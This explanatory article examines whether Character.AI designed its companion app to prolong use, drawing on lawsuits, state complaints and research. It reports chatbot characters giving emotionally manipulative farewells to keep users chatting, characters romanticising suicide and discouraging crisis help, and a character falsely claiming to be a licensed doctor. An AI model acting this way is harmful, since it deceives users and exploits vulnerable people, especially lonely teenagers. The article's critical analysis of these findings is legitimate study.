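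State attorneys general made a similar argument in a letter to Character Technologies and 12 other AI companies, quoted in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. They wrote that businesses "benefitting from children's engagement" had legal duties to those children as consumers. The Kentucky Attorney General went further, alleging that Character.AI's characters put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

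These critics don't all argue in the same way, but their case against the business model depends on four claims:

1. The company earns more when people use the app more.
2. It therefore designed the app to prolong use.
3. Longer use, or the features that produce it, harms some users.
4. The company would not give up the revenue unless someone forced it to.

### Did longer use bring in more money?

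From mid-2025 it did, through ads and later through Charms. The link was weaker for c.ai+, which had a flat fee.

Character.AI introduced ads too late for them to explain the use at issue in the first lawsuits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents later sued, died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell died in 2024. Sewell paid for c.ai+, according to his mother's complaint, but the company earned no more from him on days when he chatted longer.

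Long use was valuable to the company in other ways. When it raised money in March 2023, it had no paid product, and both the company and its lead investor publicized how long people spent on the app. Heavy users were also the most likely to subscribe, because someone who visits once a month has little reason to pay to skip a queue. Kentucky alleges that the company also used children's data, without telling users, to improve its language model and generate subscription revenue.

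More revenue did not mean more profit, however. An extra hour of free chat cost Character.AI more in computing than it earned in ads, and in March 2026 the company capped some of the features that heavy users liked most. A company that only wanted to maximise time spent would not have done that. Critics can reply that start-ups often accept losses to win users, and Kentucky accuses the founders of this, under the name "blitzscaling". That reply is convincing for 2023, when investors were paying for growth, but much less so for 2026, when the company was running out of cash and each free hour used up more of it.

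### Did the company design the app to prolong use?

Garcia said the industry had built several features to hook children: human-like mannerisms, memory for personal details, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and validating their feelings. Character.AI had features like these, but that doesn't show why the company built them. Users had asked for better memory, for instance, because it made long stories more coherent, and a feature that makes an app more enjoyable can also make it harder to leave.

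Internal records would be better evidence. Records showing that the company tested several versions of a model and kept the one people used longest, even when it upset them, would largely prove the critics' point. Kentucky's lawyers evidently obtained some company material, but many of the relevant passages are blacked out in the public copy of their complaint. The readable text includes an allegation that the company created characters to match demand, market trends and holidays, but most entertainment companies do the same.

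The complaint also quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer describing his approach in January 2023 as "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Kentucky cites this as proof of recklessness. It may be, but it doesn't sound like a plan to maximise screen time.

#### What characters did when users said goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the best public evidence on app design, examines how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. Julian De Freitas, the lead researcher, works at Harvard Business School and is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.

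The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two people judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative. Some manipulative replies made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. Others ignored the farewell or role-played physical restraint.

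| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The researchers' reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app they studied as a contrast. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

Ads don't explain the pattern well. The two apps with the highest rates of manipulative farewells carried ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions. The team finished this part of the study before May 2025, when it ran an experiment based on it, so Character.AI's characters were already producing manipulative farewells before the app introduced ads.

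In that experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five manipulative replies. People who got the polite reply stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective manipulative reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

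All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other replies provoked some people into answering angrily. Many stayed to be polite. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

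These replies probably added very little to Character.AI's total use. In three other sets of chatbot conversations that the researchers examined, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If the same was true on Character.AI, about 3–6% of its conversations included a manipulative farewell. Even if each one added 82 seconds, as the most effective reply in the experiment did, the average gain would be at most about five seconds per conversation. Heavy users said goodbye more often, in over half of the longest conversations, but the gain would still be only about 11 seconds. Gains this small can't explain why people spent two hours a day on the app.

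The study does not show that anyone at Character.AI chose to make characters object when users leave. The researchers talked to popular characters, many of them presumably written by users, and a character described as a possessive boyfriend may well do so. A language model can also pick up clingy dialogue from fiction in its training data. But Flourish's score of zero suggests that a company can largely prevent such replies if it wants to. Character.AI at least tolerated them, but that doesn't prove it designed them to increase use.

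It's also doubtful that this kind of manipulation pays. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the manipulation made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

### Does heavy use harm people?

The families describe severe harm. Doe (2025), a mother who testified to the Senate anonymously, said her son developed paranoia, daily panic attacks and thoughts of self-harm during months of using Character.AI. She said he also lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family. According to Kentucky's summary of his mother's lawsuit, Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

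These accounts are good evidence that some young people became deeply attached to characters while their mental health collapsed. They don't show how common this was among millions of users, or what would have happened to the same teenagers without the app.

Some of the dangers had little to do with how long people chatted. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator describes telling a character called Emilie that he felt sad and empty. Emilie offered to assess him, claimed to be a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. The state accused the company of practising medicine unlawfully, but not of prolonging use.

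Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding characters that romanticised suicide, including one that discouraged her team from contacting a crisis line. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, Juliana told characters about her suicidal intentions 55 times, and the app did not alert her parents. Better moderation and crisis procedures could have addressed these failures without reducing time on the app, though people who chat for longer have more chances to encounter them.

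#### Lonely users and long hours

The most relevant research on ordinary users is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a Stanford-led study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues. They surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed more than 4,000 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. People who used characters for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they chatted intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

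That pattern could arise because characters made people unhappy or because unhappy people sought out characters. The researchers found some support for the second explanation, since users with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true, since someone who starts chatting because they are lonely may then put off seeing friends.

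In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

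The randomised trial's finding about heavy use is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what about, but not for how long. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, while many people go to Character.AI for fiction or romance.

Other, earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. One of their datasets comes from a study in which participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, an eighth of the two hours a day that Character.AI reported for its active users. A short daily chat could comfort someone even if several hours a day left them worse off.

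None of these studies randomly assigned people to chat for two hours a day instead of 15 minutes, which would best test the critics' argument. Long use probably harmed some vulnerable users, given how closely the families' accounts match the pattern in the surveys. There is much less reason to think it harmed the typical adult on Character.AI.

### Would the company have given up the revenue unprompted?

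In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, the largest reduction in use it had accepted for safety. It had introduced smaller safety measures over the previous year, most of them soon after a lawsuit.

| Pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Garcia sued on 22 October 2024 | The same day, it announced a notice after an hour-long session, a suicide-prevention pop-up and changes to the models minors used |
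| Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024 | Three days later, it announced limits on which characters minors could use |
| No new lawsuit in the preceding days | In March 2025 it introduced reports showing parents how much time their teenagers spent with each character |
| Three more families sued in September 2025, the month of the Senate hearing | On 29 October it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors |

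The company must have started work on some of these changes before the lawsuits, because it couldn't have adjusted its models in a day. It may have known the suits were coming. Even so, the dates fit Harrison Dupré's description of the company's approach to safety as "deeply reactive".

The time-related measures were mild. The hourly notice told people how long they had been chatting but did not stop them. Teenagers could avoid the parental reports by changing the email address on their account, according to press coverage that Kentucky cites. The company imposed an actual time limit on minors only during the four-week transition before the ban.

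Character.AI said it had banned teens from talking to its chatbots partly because of questions from regulators (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It also said it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety", and it went further than its competitors.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affected children and how they made money from engagement. Such orders compel companies to answer questions but don't accuse them of breaking the law. Character.AI's answers could reveal more about its motives than the public lawsuits do, but the commission does not appear to have published any findings.

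#### What the change cost

Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, said that earlier protections had already driven away much of Character.AI's under-18 audience and that "we do expect some churn to happen further", according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* warned that, with fewer teenagers on the app, some advertisers could find it harder to reach Generation Alpha, the age group born from about 2010.

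No one has published how much revenue the change lost the company, so this estimate is rough. Minors held about a tenth of its US accounts. If they also brought in a tenth of its revenue, which was probably about $3 million a month that autumn, the change put at most $300,000 a month at risk. If they also accounted for a tenth of computing costs, serving them cost about $1 million a month.

On those assumptions, Character.AI saved money when it lost its teenage users. The true figures could be quite different, because teenagers may have used the app more or less than adults did, and many had registered as adults. But in 2025 the company was spending so much more on computing than it earned that teenagers would have had to be unusually profitable for their loss to hurt its monthly finances. The main loss was future growth, since teenagers who used the app might have paid for it as adults.

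The ban is limited evidence of the company's priorities. Character.AI gave up a large group of users under pressure, at a time when they were probably losing it money, so it's unclear what the company would have done if those users had been profitable or if no one had sued.

The states were not satisfied either. They told the bankruptcy court that nothing obliged the company to keep the ban and that a buyer could drop it, as Bot Mutiny reports. The ban did not cover Stories, a feature in which users set up scenarios for characters to act out. Children could also evade the ban with a false birth date, as *60 Minutes* researchers did after the company announced the change. The states had tried to negotiate terms with Character.AI before the bankruptcy, without success.

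### Free access and adults' choices

Long use is not in itself a sign of harm. People spend whole evenings on novels and video games, and an adult who writes a story with a character for two hours may be having a good time. Anand told CNN (2025) that he wanted people to create stories on the app instead of consuming "brain rot" on social media. Writing a story takes more effort than scrolling, but that doesn't help someone who finds it hard to stop.

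In *Of course they're putting ads in AI* (2026), Bryan Kim argues that ads let companies offer AI to people who can't or won't pay for a subscription. Kim is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led Character.AI's 2023 funding round, so his firm had a financial interest in the argument. The argument is still reasonable, because most of Character.AI's users didn't subscribe, and without ads the company would have had even less money to keep chat free for them.

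Kim's argument works better for AI in general than for Character.AI. Its ad revenue fell well short of the cost of free chats, so money from investors and Google paid for much of the free access. Kim conceded that companion products had not yet reached the point "where they can reliably monetize via ads". He also listed companionship and coding as the two uses of AI that people had shown they would pay for. That makes subscriptions a more realistic alternative to ads for companion apps than for most consumer AI, although many people who now chat for free would lose access.

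Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the under-18 ban as a "good first step" but told Nolan that it left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependence, in adults as well as children. The company could have changed some of those features without taking long stories away from the adults who enjoyed them. Letting people leave when they said goodbye, as Flourish did, would have shortened each conversation by only a few seconds.
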